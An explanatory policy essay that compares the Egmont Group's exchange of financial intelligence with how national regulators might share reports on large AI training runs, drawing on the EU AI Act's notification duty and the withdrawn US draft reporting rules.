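# The Egmont Group of financial intelligence units as a model for sharing reports on AI training runs

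## What do financial intelligence units do, and why compare them with compute regulators?

The Egmont Group is the international body of financial intelligence units (FIUs). An FIU is the national agency that receives reports of suspected money laundering and terrorist financing from banks and other businesses, analyses them, and passes the results to the police or prosecutors. The group began in 1995 and had 186 members in July 2026. It gives members a protected channel for exchanging information, the Egmont Secure Web, sets binding rules on what they may do with that information, and has a procedure for suspending members that break the rules.

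Some governments now also collect, or plan to collect, reports on the very large computations that produce AI models. A company can run such a computation outside its home country, much as a bank's customer can hold accounts abroad. This raises the question of whether the agencies that receive these reports could exchange them as FIUs do.

### From the bank to the police

A bank or other covered business must send its FIU a suspicious transaction report when it suspects a crime. Kellerman's *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* gives an everyday American example. A bank client who runs an all-cash beauty parlour starts making regular payments of $9,999 to an unknown account in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The payments look suspicious partly because they are one dollar below $10,000, a well-known US reporting threshold. The bank files a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the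 US Treasury bureau that serves as the country's FIU.

The Egmont Group's *Information Paper on Financial Intelligence Units and the Egmont Group*, from about 2001, describes what happens next. The FIU adds whatever law enforcement already knows about the people involved. It may also ask a foreign FIU for information. In the beauty parlour case, it would most obviously ask who owns the account in Juárez. If the analysis supports the suspicion, the FIU hands the case to a prosecutor.

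Banks report to an FIU rather than straight to the police partly because they were often reluctant to give the authorities information that might relate to a crime but did not obviously point to one, and most of the people in such reports may be innocent. The paper describes the FIU as a "buffer" and an "honest broker" between the banks and the investigators. Some countries also needed a single clearinghouse because several police and judicial bodies had overlapping powers to investigate money laundering. According to the paper, the arrangement has often increased trust in the whole system, though this is the Egmont Group's own account and includes no measurements.

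Some countries separate their financial intelligence unit from police and prosecutors more than others do. Of the 139 members that answered a 2025 survey in the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), 102 described themselves as administrative units, 18 as law-enforcement units, 2 as judicial units and 17 as hybrids. Besides analysing reports, 97 can postpone or suspend a transaction, and 70 supervise the businesses that report to them.

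FIUs also receive more reports than their staff can read. FinCEN took in 4.6 million suspicion reports in 2023 with a staff of about 300. Kellerman calculated that if half the staff did nothing but analyse reports, each would have to get through at least 118 every working day. The most advanced FIUs, including the Dutch one, have responded by treating reports as entries in a searchable database, which Kellerman sees as having a drawback for privacy. Reporting on suspicion was a compromise in which the state would see a customer's affairs only when something looked wrong. As an FIU stores and searches more reports, it comes closer to monitoring everyone.

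### Brussels, 1995

An electronic transfer can move money across the world in seconds, but an FIU's legal powers end at its country's border. In the early 1990s several countries set up units for their own purposes, with little thought of a network. Their staff often met at events of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, and their conversations there led to the idea of a separate meeting. The Belgian and American units took the initiative together, according to *Egmont Group*, a short history by the Belgian unit, CTIF-CFI. The meeting took place on 9 June 1995 at the Egmont-Arenberg Palace in Brussels, and 13 of the agencies became the founding members.

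The Egmont Group at first had no agreed test for membership. It settled on a definition of an FIU in Rome in November 1996 and applied it in Madrid the following June, when 28 agencies met it. A charter followed in 2007. The current version, revised in November 2025 (Egmont Group, 2025), uses the FATF's definition of an FIU as a national centre that receives and analyses suspicious transaction reports and other relevant information, and disseminates the results.

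The Egmont Group had 58 members in 2001 and 182 after its plenary meeting in July 2025. A year later, its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026) announced the admission of units from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, which brought the total to 186.

### Compute and training-run reports

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer questions. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP counts the total work done, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of the hardware. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second,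 would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

Few developers own that many chips. Many rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the term "compute provider" to technology companies that supply computing power to their own AI teams, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

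Compute providers are useful to a regulator because they already keep most of the relevant figures. They bill by the chip-hour and know which chips a customer has rented. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers can therefore work out the total FLOP without opening the customer's code or data. It is harder for them to tell what the compute is being used for. Training and inference can both use a lot of compute, and a provider may have to infer which is under way from how the chips are connected and used.

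A training-run report is a notice to a government that a training run above a set size is planned, under way or finished. Either the developer or the compute provider may file it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that a developer could disclose in advance the run's expected start and end dates, its expected compute in FLOP, a description of the training data (including whether it contains biological sequences), and the model's expected capabilities with an assessment of the risks. A compute regulator, as the term is used here, is the national body, existing or proposed, that receives such reports.

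The bank in the beauty parlour case reported its client because something looked wrong, whereas a developer reports a training run because it is large, even if nobody suspects anything. Finance also has reports that don't depend on suspicion. Egmont members received about 852 million threshold reports in 2024, against 22.6 million reports of suspicious or unusual transactions. Reports made without suspicion can be poor leads. Kellerman recounts how the Dutch FIU received 1.9 million reports in 2019 under a single rule about transactions linked to high-risk countries, and found that 686 had to do with suspicious activity. Large training runs are far rarer than bank transfers, so a compute regulator would not be overwhelmed by reports, but it would have to judge for itself which runs were suspicious.

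### What one government can see

FIUs and compute regulators are both limited to what businesses in their own countries report. FinCEN can learn that $9,999 is sent to Juárez every week without knowing whose account receives it. A compute regulator can learn that a foreign company has rented ten thousand chips in the regulator's country without knowing what the company has rented elsewhere.

Some customers will deliberately split their compute use to avoid being reported. In banking, "structuring" means breaking a large transaction into pieces that each stay below the reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect developers to try the same with compute by dividing a project into smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its compute over several providers or jurisdictions. Splitting has drawbacks, though. Egan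 and Heim observed in 2023 that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections between the chips, and that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so providers tend to know about them early. How much this protects against evasion is partly a technical question. The legal gap between countries exists even without evasion, because a company may train in one country and have its headquarters in another.

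The Egmont Group has existed for thirty years, but financial intelligence units (FIUs) still receive reports they cannot match across borders, according to participants at an October 2026 summit. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime summarises their conclusions in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

### Who has borrowed from finance

Compute governance first borrowed know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks must perform. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run them. Above a set amount of compute, a provider would verify the customer's identity and ultimate owner, ask what the compute is for, keep records, and report customers that match a government profile of high risk. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would administer the scheme. Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking, where US regulators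 did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade. Banks largely ignored those duties until a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Later writers have found it uncontroversial to extend the checks from banks to cloud companies, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "natural extension".

Heim and colleagues generalised the idea a year later. They described compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies that could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off their access. Their precedents include banks' duties under anti-money-laundering rules and airlines' passenger checks. They also thought many countries would need to adopt the scheme, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

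At the international level, most authors use the FATF as their model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names it, along with the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, as a model for an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper places self-reporting of training runs among the least intrusive forms of monitoring. A commentary in Fortune (2026) rejects nuclear arms control as an analogy, on the grounds that private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

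The Egmont Group is rarely discussed in this literature. Egan and Heim mention it once, in a box on lessons from banking, as part of the "intelligence architecture" behind customer checks, but they model their own proposed international body on the FATF. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the group among the institutions that keep anti-money-laundering rules working across borders, but the paper is about overseeing inference. The closest suggestion is in the Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, which presents collaboration among national FIUs as an example for government AI safety institutes. None of these works appears to explain how an Egmont-style network for training-run reports would operate.

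*Beyond Training* also gives a reason to doubt the comparison. It finds financial monitoring a good match for inference, which consists of huge numbers of small transactions with many providers, but arms control a better match for the hardware behind frontier training, which sits in a few large facilities. This is a strong argument against copying how FIUs sift reports, because a compute regulator would have few to sift. The case for copying how FIUs share information with each other is less affected, because two regulators that each hold half the facts about a company have the same difficulty however many reports they receive.

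### What "pooling" reports can mean

People who want governments to share information about training runs may have different arrangements in mind. With a central database, every country sends its reports to one place, where authorised users can search all of them. With automatic exchange, each country keeps its own reports but sends agreed categories of data to its partners on a schedule, as tax authorities already do with data on bank accounts held by foreign residents. With case-by-case exchange, each country keeps its reports and releases specific information when a partner asks for it or when it thinks a partner should know.

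Egmont works case by case. Its charter commits members to exchange information "upon request and spontaneously", and a spontaneous disclosure is simply information that one unit sends another without being asked. The group holds no common store of its members' suspicious transaction reports. (Nor does it resemble the International AI Agency that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed, which would monitor national regimes from above.)

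Most reports of suspicious or unusual transactions probably never leave the country where a bank filed them. In 2024 Egmont Group members received 22,601,956 such reports. They sent one another 22,625 requests for information, roughly one for every thousand reports, and made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to FIUs and other authorities abroad. The ratio of requests to reports is only a rough guide to how selective the sharing is, because a single request can cover more than 50 people or companies and the number of units supplying figures changes from year to year.

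Exchange between financial intelligence units (FIUs) depends on somebody first noticing something. An FIU asks about an account because a payment looked odd, and it volunteers a report that seems to concern another country. This limit on sharing is largely intentional, because banks' reports include many innocent customers. A compute regulator would have much less reason to ask about, or volunteer, a correctly filed notice of a large, lawful training run.

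## Which training-run reports do governments collect?

A network of compute regulators could share only the information its members hold, and most would hold very little. The European Union has the clearest reporting duty, under which developers must tell the European Commission about their largest models. The United States created a similar duty in 2023 and drafted detailed rules for developers and cloud companies, but a new president revoked the order behind them in January 2025. Most other governments that regulate large models ask about safety measures or accidents rather than the training run.

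### The European notification

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as one unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach that total in about twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

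The duty to notify falls on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duty doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a Californian company that trains in Texas must notify the Commission if it is going to offer the model in Europe. A company that trains in Europe but sells only elsewhere may not have to notify. Some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, for example when the model runs a process essential to a service for other people.

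The European Commission's *Article 52*, which carries the Act's text as of July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers set aside chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must track the compute it actually uses in case the total rises.

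The notification itself can be very short. The Act requires only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not legally binding, explain how the Commission reads the Act's duties. It expects an estimate of the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a description of how the provider reached it. There are two common methods. The first starts from the hardware:

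C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that speed in use. The second starts from the model, and works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A provider that uses the first method may reveal the size of its cluster and the length of the run, but with the second method the Commission may learn nothing about the hardware, not even which country it is in.

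The figure is also hard to match with other records. Providers must count the compute they use for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including data they throw away, but can leave out failed experiments and safety evaluations. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a reported 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> could mean a true value of about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cloud company's billing records for the same project could show a quite different total even if everyone reported honestly.

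Providers notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, through a protected filing system called EU SEND. According to the European Commission, providers also use the system to report serious incidents, and those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice use it to file their safety frameworks and a report on each model. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office therefore probably knows much more about a model than its compute.

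The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching it until a year later. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to withdraw a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The threshold may change, since the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

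### What the Commission may pass on

Some of the information will be public, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A foreign regulator can learn from the list that a model exists and was probably trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would need the Commission's help to learn the compute estimate, the method behind it or anything in the safety documents.

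The Act's confidentiality rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They allow the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU "where necessary", if they have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection. One agreement among all the members of a compute network could therefore meet the condition, if its protections were good enough. The article permits exchange but doesn't require it, so the Commission could still refuse a request from a regulator that had signed.

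The same article limits how much data there will be to exchange. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once it has served the purpose they obtained it for. Old reports are part of what makes FIUs useful, because an account that looked harmless three years ago may turn up in a new case. A compute regulator that follows the European rule might have deleted a file by the time a foreign regulator asked for it.

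### The American order and its two draft rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on their training of very large models, the security of those models and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European one, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

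Before then the Department of Commerce had proposed two rules to implement the order. The later one was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second over fast internal connections. At full speed such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the government would have known who was able to train a reportable model as well as who planned to.

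The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to the law firm Baker Botts' note *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. Companies with nothing to report would in some cases have had to confirm that every quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. These confirmations would be useful in an exchange between countries, because a regulator that holds one can tell a foreign colleague that a company has denied training anything above the threshold. This is more informative than having no file on the company.

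The other rule, from January 2024, was for cloud companies. It combined new reports on AI training with customer identity checks, which grew out of a 2021 order on cyberattacks. Because of that origin, the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) covers only training for foreign customers, and only large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. It contains no FLOP figure. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and could have changed them as models improved.

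A US cloud company would have had 15 days to report after such a transaction took place or after learning of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have reported to the US company, which had to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report had two parts:

- **The customer:** name, address, ultimate owners, means of payment, contact details, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account.
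- **The training run:** the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the type of AI chip, how the customer protects the trained model, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

Under the draft, a US company that invests in a foreign startup by giving it cloud credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe that the startup would use them for a covered model. A run that did not initially meet the technical conditions would become reportable if changes during training caused it to meet them. When one company trains a model on equipment in another company's building, the company doing the training would report.

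The draft rule named Commerce as the recipient of reports, and its reporting section did not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told Commerce that the rule would let the government bypass the Stored Communications Act, which requires a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain such customer records. It also warned that the personal information cloud companies would have to collect could make them attractive targets for attackers. Banks' reports raise a similar problem, and sending copies of either kind of report abroad would make it worse.

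Neither rule seems to have become final. AGORA listed the developers' rule as unfinished in November 2024 and the cloud rule as unfinished in March 2025, after the revocation. The 2021 order still supported the cloud rule, but that order concerned customer identity, not AI training.

### Other governments

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. The state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use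 internally. Officials may therefore learn of a powerful model before its release, although the law does not require a notice when training starts. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on safety plans and incident reports.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce the risks of those systems and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can infer from a filing that a large training run took place, but the filing is about safety measures and may contain little about when or where the run happened.

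China requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, based on a service's potential to influence public opinion rather than on compute. In March 2024, a group of Chinese scholars proposed a draft law with something closer to a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues quote its description of models that have reached "a certain level" in compute, parameters or scale of use, which gives no figure.

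At the start of 2026, neither the United Kingdom nor Japan legally required developers to report training runs. British officials test advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes research and use, and asks businesses to cooperate with government policy.

An exchange network would therefore start out very lopsided. The Commission could answer some questions about large models, but the United States, which has many of the leading developers, has no federal reporting rule of the kind it proposed in 2024. It would also have little to offer in return for the Commission's files, which matters because the system depends on members wanting each other's information.

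### What developers and compute providers can see

The European duty applies to developers, while the American cloud rule applied to compute providers. Who has to report affects what a regulator can learn. A developer knows how much compute it has used at every provider, what data it used, what the model is for and how it performed in tests. It also has reasons to understate this information if a high figure brings extra duties or reveals its plans to competitors.

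A compute provider has less to hide about a customer's project than the developer does. Egan and Heim add that it can cut off a customer at any stage, which is impossible with chips that have already been sold. But a provider sees only the part of the project that runs on its own hardware. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at one provider and 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> at another for the same model. The total of 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> is above the European threshold, yet each provider sees an amount below it. Only the developer can add the two together, unless the providers or their regulators compare records.

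Rules for cloud customers also don't cover companies that train on their own chips, unless the rules count those companies as compute providers. The American draft dealt only with training for foreign customers, so a US company training its own model in its own data centre would have come under the separate rule for developers instead.

A regulator with both kinds of report could check one against the other. If a developer reported 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the cloud bills implied 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions, even allowing for differences in counting. The Commission receives the developer's figure, but compute providers have no matching duty to report. It can demand more information from the developer, but the answer would come from the same company that supplied the original figure.

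### How they compare with a bank's reports

The table compares an ordinary suspicious transaction report with the European notification and the report that the American draft would require from cloud companies. The details of banks' reports vary by country.

| | Suspicious transaction report | EU notification | Draft US cloud report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Suspicion of a crime | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, reached or expected | Foreign customer training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks |
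| **Who files** | The bank, about its customer | The developer, about its own model | The compute provider, about its customer |
| **Deadline** | Usually 30 days in the US | Two weeks | 15 days |
| **Quantity** | Sums of money | Estimated total compute | Estimated operations in the run |
| **Identity** | Customer and accounts | The developer | Customer, owners, payment details and internet addresses |
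| **Dates** | When the transactions took place | None required | Expected start and completion |
| **Reason for concern** | An account of what looked wrong | None required | None beyond the technical conditions |
| **Does the subject know?** | No, the bank must keep it secret | Yes | Probably, since providers need a procedure for notifying customers |

The most important difference for an exchange network is whether a report gives a reason for concern. In the beauty parlour case, an analyst in Mexico could see at once from the American report why the payments to Juárez might matter. The figure 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on its own would give a foreign regulator no such lead. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold should be used to select models for further scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. If they are right, the material most worth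 sharing will often be in the answers to a regulator's follow-up questions rather than in the first report.

Banks' threshold reports are a much closer match because they also depend on size. An American bank must report a cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, even if it has no reason to suspect the customer, and must add together a person's cash transactions from the same day. FIUs can search these reports when a suspicion arises from another source.

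A threshold can also make activity just below it suspicious, as it did with the payments of $9,999. Somebody might train a series of models at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. The compute provider would be best placed to spot the pattern, but the European rules do not require it to report, and the developer is unlikely to report itself.

The AI Office has other ways to hear about such a case. It has opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. The Commission can also designate a model it learns about from someone other than the developer. An employee's tip that a company has left half of a training run out of its estimate would resemble a suspicious transaction report much more than the notification does. It would also give the AI Office a specific question to ask a regulator in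 the country where the chips are.

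## How does information pass between financial intelligence units, and how well does it work?

An FIU that needs information from another country writes directly to that country's FIU. Police and prosecutors who want evidence from another country usually have to use mutual legal assistance, a formal process between governments that can be slow. FIUs can move faster because they exchange leads, which help an analyst decide whether a case is worth pursuing. Investigators may later have to obtain the same information through formal channels before they can use it in court.

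The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) sets out the rules, which bind every member. The Heads of FIU, a governing body made up of the head of each member unit, last revised the Principles in July 2025. The group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024) adds non-binding practical advice.

### Asking about the account in Juárez

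Suppose FinCEN wants to know who owns the Mexican account that receives $9,999 a week from the beauty parlour. Its analysts should first assess whether the answer is likely to help the case, because many suspicious transaction reports mention a foreign country and most don't justify a request. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a short guide for FIU staff from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, recommends this preliminary assessment. It also warns against "fishing expeditions", in which a unit asks for everything about somebody in the hope of finding something.

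FinCEN may also need an agreement with the Mexican FIU. Some countries' laws let their FIU exchange information only with units that have signed a memorandum of understanding with it. The Egmont Group prefers exchange without such agreements, but it offers a model text to units that need one. Members signed 47 agreements at their July 2025 meeting, according to the Egmont Group's *2025 Egmont Plenary, Luxembourg* (2025), and another 33 a year later. The 186 members form 17,205 possible pairs, so the network would work badly if every pair needed its own agreement.

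The request has to describe the case, explain how it is linked to Mexico, and state why FinCEN wants the information and how it will use it. The link here is that the money goes to a Mexican account. FinCEN would describe the weekly payments, point out that each is one dollar below the reporting threshold, and ask who owns the account and where the money goes next. The questions should be specific. If FinCEN wanted ten years of bank statements, it would have to explain why the whole period was relevant.

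The group's operational guidance includes a sample form with spaces for names, aliases, dates of birth, passport numbers, addresses and bank accounts, followed by eight questions about the investigation. These include whether court proceedings are under way, whether the authorities expect to seize assets, and which other countries are involved. FinCEN should also say whether the Mexican FIU may show the request to anyone else, since the bank in Juárez might have to see part of it. An authorising official signs the form.

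FinCEN can mark the request as urgent if it gives a good reason. Since 2025 the Principles have limited urgent requests to cases where a timely response is critical. They also discourage an urgent request if the police have already asked for the same information through another channel. If the Mexican unit disagrees about the urgency, the two units are supposed to talk and find a solution.

FinCEN then sends the request over the Egmont Secure Web. The Mexican FIU should acknowledge it, ideally with its own case number and the contact details of the analyst assigned to it. The analyst searches Mexican records on FinCEN's behalf. Under Principle 18, the Mexican unit should be able to share everything it could have obtained for a domestic case, subject to any restrictions either unit imposes. This could include company registers, police records and earlier reports from Mexican banks.

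If the records don't identify the owner, the Mexican unit may have to ask the bank. The guidance suggests that the unit speak to FinCEN first, in case contacting the bank would interfere with the American investigation.

The Heads of FIU encourage members to send at least an interim answer within 30 business days, or about six weeks. The answer can be partial, or simply that the unit found nothing. In six weeks, the beauty parlour would send almost another $60,000 to Juárez. The older, non-binding guidance suggests a full response within one month if possible, with more time if the unit has to consult outside databases or a bank. An urgent request can carry a shorter deadline, which the receiving unit should do its best to meet.

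When the Mexican FIU answers, it specifies how FinCEN may use the information, including which authorities may receive it. If the Mexican FIU later asks for feedback, FinCEN should, where possible, explain how it used the information and what its analysis found.

A Mexican bank might file a report about the same account eight months later. The guidance suggests that FIUs keep track of old requests so that they can pass on such news without being asked again. A compute regulator would also need to have kept the original request to do this, which the EU's deletion rule could prevent.

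### Reciprocity and refusals

Members exchange information on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that each should be willing and able to do for the others roughly what they do for it. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC define reciprocity as the capacity and practice of obtaining and sharing "similar information", which need not be identical. An FIU that has access to tax records can exchange information with one that doesn't, as long as each uses its domestic powers to help the other.

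Two compute regulators could probably meet this standard by exchanging different kinds of data. For example, the EU's AI Office might share a developer's compute estimate and receive a cloud company's records in return.

An FIU may refuse a request when:

- the requesting unit cannot protect the information effectively;
- the requesting unit doesn't reciprocate, or has repeatedly cooperated poorly;
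- an answer would impede an investigation or court case in its own country;
- the information falls under legal privilege, such as a lawyer's confidential dealings with a client.

An FIU that refuses a request must justify the refusal and make every effort to explain it. It may not refuse just because the case also involves tax, because banks have a duty of secrecy, or because the requesting FIU belongs to the police while it is an administrative agency. The last rule matters because most members are administrative units but some belong to the police.

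The reciprocity ground for refusing requests lets an FIU protect itself from a partner that asks for a lot and gives little back, but the Egmont Group does not define how many poor replies count as "recurring inadequate cooperation". The refusing unit decides this itself, at least at first. The other unit may respond by cooperating less, and the two could then each refuse requests because of the other's refusals.

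National law is a harder obstacle to remove. An Egmont project on the financing of the Islamic State found that several participating FIUs couldn't share information while an investigation or a mutual legal assistance request was under way. The Egmont Group points out that the information could be most useful at that stage. The Principles now allow such a refusal only if the exchange would impede the investigation, but an FIU still has to obey its own country's law. The group suggests that units in this position put the police or prosecutors of the two countries in direct contact and press for changes to the law.

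### Asking many units at once

FinCEN knew to ask Mexico because the payments went there. If it had known only that the beauty parlour's owner had money somewhere abroad, it might have wanted to send the same question to all 185 other members.

Under Principle 25, a unit that sends a request to several FIUs at once should clearly explain what links the case to those countries. It shouldn't use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient. FinCEN could still write to five FIUs if money had passed through banks in all five countries, as long as it explained the route.

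One reason for the rule is workload. If the 139 units that answered the group's survey sent all the requests counted for 2024, they averaged about 163 each that year. If every member sent one request a month to the whole network, each FIU would receive 185 a month. Most would concern people with no connection to its country, and the relevant ones would take longer to answer.

A request names somebody and describes what they may have done, so sending it to more units also raises the risk that a leak will violate that person's privacy.

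Investigations under these rules tend to spread from one country to the next. The Mexican FIU might discover that the Juárez account sends its money on to Panama, and FinCEN could then write to Panama's FIU with a proper explanation of the link. The Egmont Group encourages units to widen exchanges like this if those who supplied the information agree. This works well for following a trail, but Principle 25 gives a unit little help when it suspects that something is happening abroad but doesn't know where.

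### Volunteered information and joint analysis

FIUs can also share information without being asked. If the Mexican unit had noticed the payments first, it could have sent FinCEN a spontaneous disclosure about them. FinCEN would not have had to reply, although since 2025 the receiving unit should try to give feedback if a disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution.

Members made nearly five such disclosures for every request in 2024, counting those to other authorities abroad. The number may be high partly because a disclosure commits the sender to little. The sender doesn't need to draft questions or wait for an answer, and the standard cover letter describes the material as intelligence that requires no action from the recipient.

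The sender often can't tell whether the information will be useful. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC therefore recommend that units tell each other in advance which kinds of crime interest them most. Units can then select what they send, and their partners are less likely to receive more reports than they have time to read.

In joint analysis, two or more FIUs examine a case or a trend together and share their information, methods and tools. This is useful when no single unit has enough information to write a good request. Suppose several American beauty parlours were sending money to several accounts in Juárez. FinCEN would see the senders and the Mexican FIU would see who withdrew the cash, and the pattern might become obvious only when they combined their information.

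Joint analysis remains a supplement to ordinary requests. The Egmont Group dates its first multilateral information-sharing project to 2016, when it worked on the financing of the Islamic State. More recently, the units of Poland, Estonia, Ukraine and Lithuania have worked on the operational side of a joint analysis project. In January 2026 one of the group's working groups approved a new project to develop joint analysis further, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG/RG Meetings, Arusha, Tanzania* (2026).

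### The Egmont Secure Web

Members exchange requests, replies and documents over the Egmont Secure Web, a protected system that dates from 1997, two years after the group's first meeting. Each member keeps its own database of suspicious transaction reports, and the system does not give other members access to it. FinCEN, for example, cannot log in to another unit's database and search for the owner of the Juárez account.

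For years FinCEN ran the system for everybody. The best public description from that period is FinCEN's *Egmont Secure Website (ESW) Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2016). It describes two main services, encrypted email between FIUs and a library of reference documents, and states that the system was "only used as a transmission medium". A message stayed on the server until the recipient collected it, which took between a few minutes and a few days, and only an addressee with the right private key could decrypt it. Backups existed in case of a disaster. The only personal information the system itself kept was about its users, such as names, job titles and contact details.

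An FIU could not get an account until the Heads of FIU had approved its membership. FinCEN reviewed the accounts every quarter. Its staff monitored the system's security, but a login notice stated that they did not read users' messages. Encryption partly backed up this promise, though members still had to trust an American agency to design and maintain the software.

In 2023 the group replaced this arrangement with a new Secure Web that it manages itself. Under the charter, all members jointly own the system. The Heads of FIU set its strategy and main policies, a small board drawn from the membership oversees it, and the group's secretariat handles daily operations and security. The group's chair can cut off a member's access in an emergency if the member poses a security threat.

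Members pay for the system through annual dues. Each FIU pays a base amount plus an amount based on the size of its country's economy and, to a lesser extent, income per person, subject to a minimum and a maximum. Small countries can therefore use the same system as large ones while paying less.

The Egmont Group uses the new system for collaboration and training as well as mail. Members can find seminar recordings and a training library there. Some outside organisations that work with the group can obtain limited access.

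The change of operator matters for sharing reports on AI training runs because the governments with the most to exchange may also distrust one another. A regulator might be reluctant to send details of its country's largest training runs over a system that a rival government had built, even with strong encryption. Joint ownership would help, although the members would still need to agree on who writes the code and who inspects it.

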